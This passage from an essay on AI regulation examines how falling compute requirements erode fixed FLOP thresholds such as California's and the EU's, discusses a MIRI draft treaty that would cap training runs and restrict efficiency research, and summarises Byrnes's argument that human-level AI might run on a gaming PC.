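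Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, and that the compute needed for it then falls tenfold every two years. After two years a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is enough, and California's threshold no longer covers the capability. The European threshold stops covering it after four years. In general,

years covered = log₁₀(compute needed at first ÷ threshold) × years per tenfold fall

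The rate in this example, about 3.2-fold a year, is close to the 200% annual gain that Astral Codex Ten used. The table shows other rates.

| Fall in the compute needed | Covered by 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered by 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold a year, as Cotra assumed | 9 years | 18 years |
| Tenfold every two years | 2 years | 4 years |
| Tenfold a year, which Epoch AI considers possible | 1 year | 2 years |
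| 60-fold a year, the highest estimate from MIRI | 7 months | 13 months |

If no method could produce the capability with less than 3×10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold would cover it permanently, while California's would still stop covering it after two years. A fixed threshold can therefore last permanently only if every method needs more computation than the threshold, and nobody has shown that this is so. A threshold could also last longer than the table suggests if much of the recent algorithmic progress helps only very large runs.

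Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but at the rate in the example, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to 10²¹ within ten years. Training the Tiny Recursive Model took at most about that much computation, or three days on four chips, and no regulator could inspect every run of that size. The largest runs also keep growing, so a fixed threshold applies to more developers every year, and those developers have reason to ask for a higher threshold.

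### Why a treaty would restrict research

MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and allow them to be monitored. GPT-3's training run would fall in the monitored range, and MAI-Thinking-1's would be banned. The agreement would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient.

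The second restriction makes sense only if the minimum for superintelligence might be below the cap. If every method needed at least 10²⁵ FLOP, a cap of 10²⁴ would be enough without restricting research. If only today's methods need that much, each improvement in efficiency weakens the cap, which the restriction on research is meant to prevent. In the earlier example, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would fit under the cap in six years.

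Restricting research has a serious drawback, because the same ideas make AI cheaper for harmless uses. It would also be much harder to enforce than a cap on computing. A data centre with thousands of chips is easy to spot, but a few people can work on an algorithm with a whiteboard and a small computer. Someone confident that general intelligence needs enormous scale could reasonably reject this part of the treaty and keep the cap. Someone who expects a method that needs far less computing has to accept the drawback, look for other safeguards or conclude that a ban can't last.

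Byrnes thinks that a gaming PC may be enough for human-level AI. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that regulation and monitoring look plausible if such a system needs thousands of advanced chips, but much less plausible if it runs on a machine that people already have at home. About 130,000 of the graphics cards in question had been sold when he wrote. He gives little weight to the argument that inventing the algorithms early is safer because fewer chips exist, since he thinks there are already far too many.

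Byrnes considers the objection that large organisations would always have more powerful AI than someone with one PC, and could use it to defend everyone else. He doubts they would. Governments already have far more expertise and money than any single laboratory, yet they haven't managed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Whether an AI can plan the release of a new pathogen also depends on its own ability, whatever larger systems can do.

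By his comparison with human learning, training a human-level AI could take about 6×10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of MIRI's cap. A run of that size would have to be declared, but the treaty's ban on large runs wouldn't prevent it. The treaty would therefore depend on its monitoring and on nobody having discovered the algorithm.
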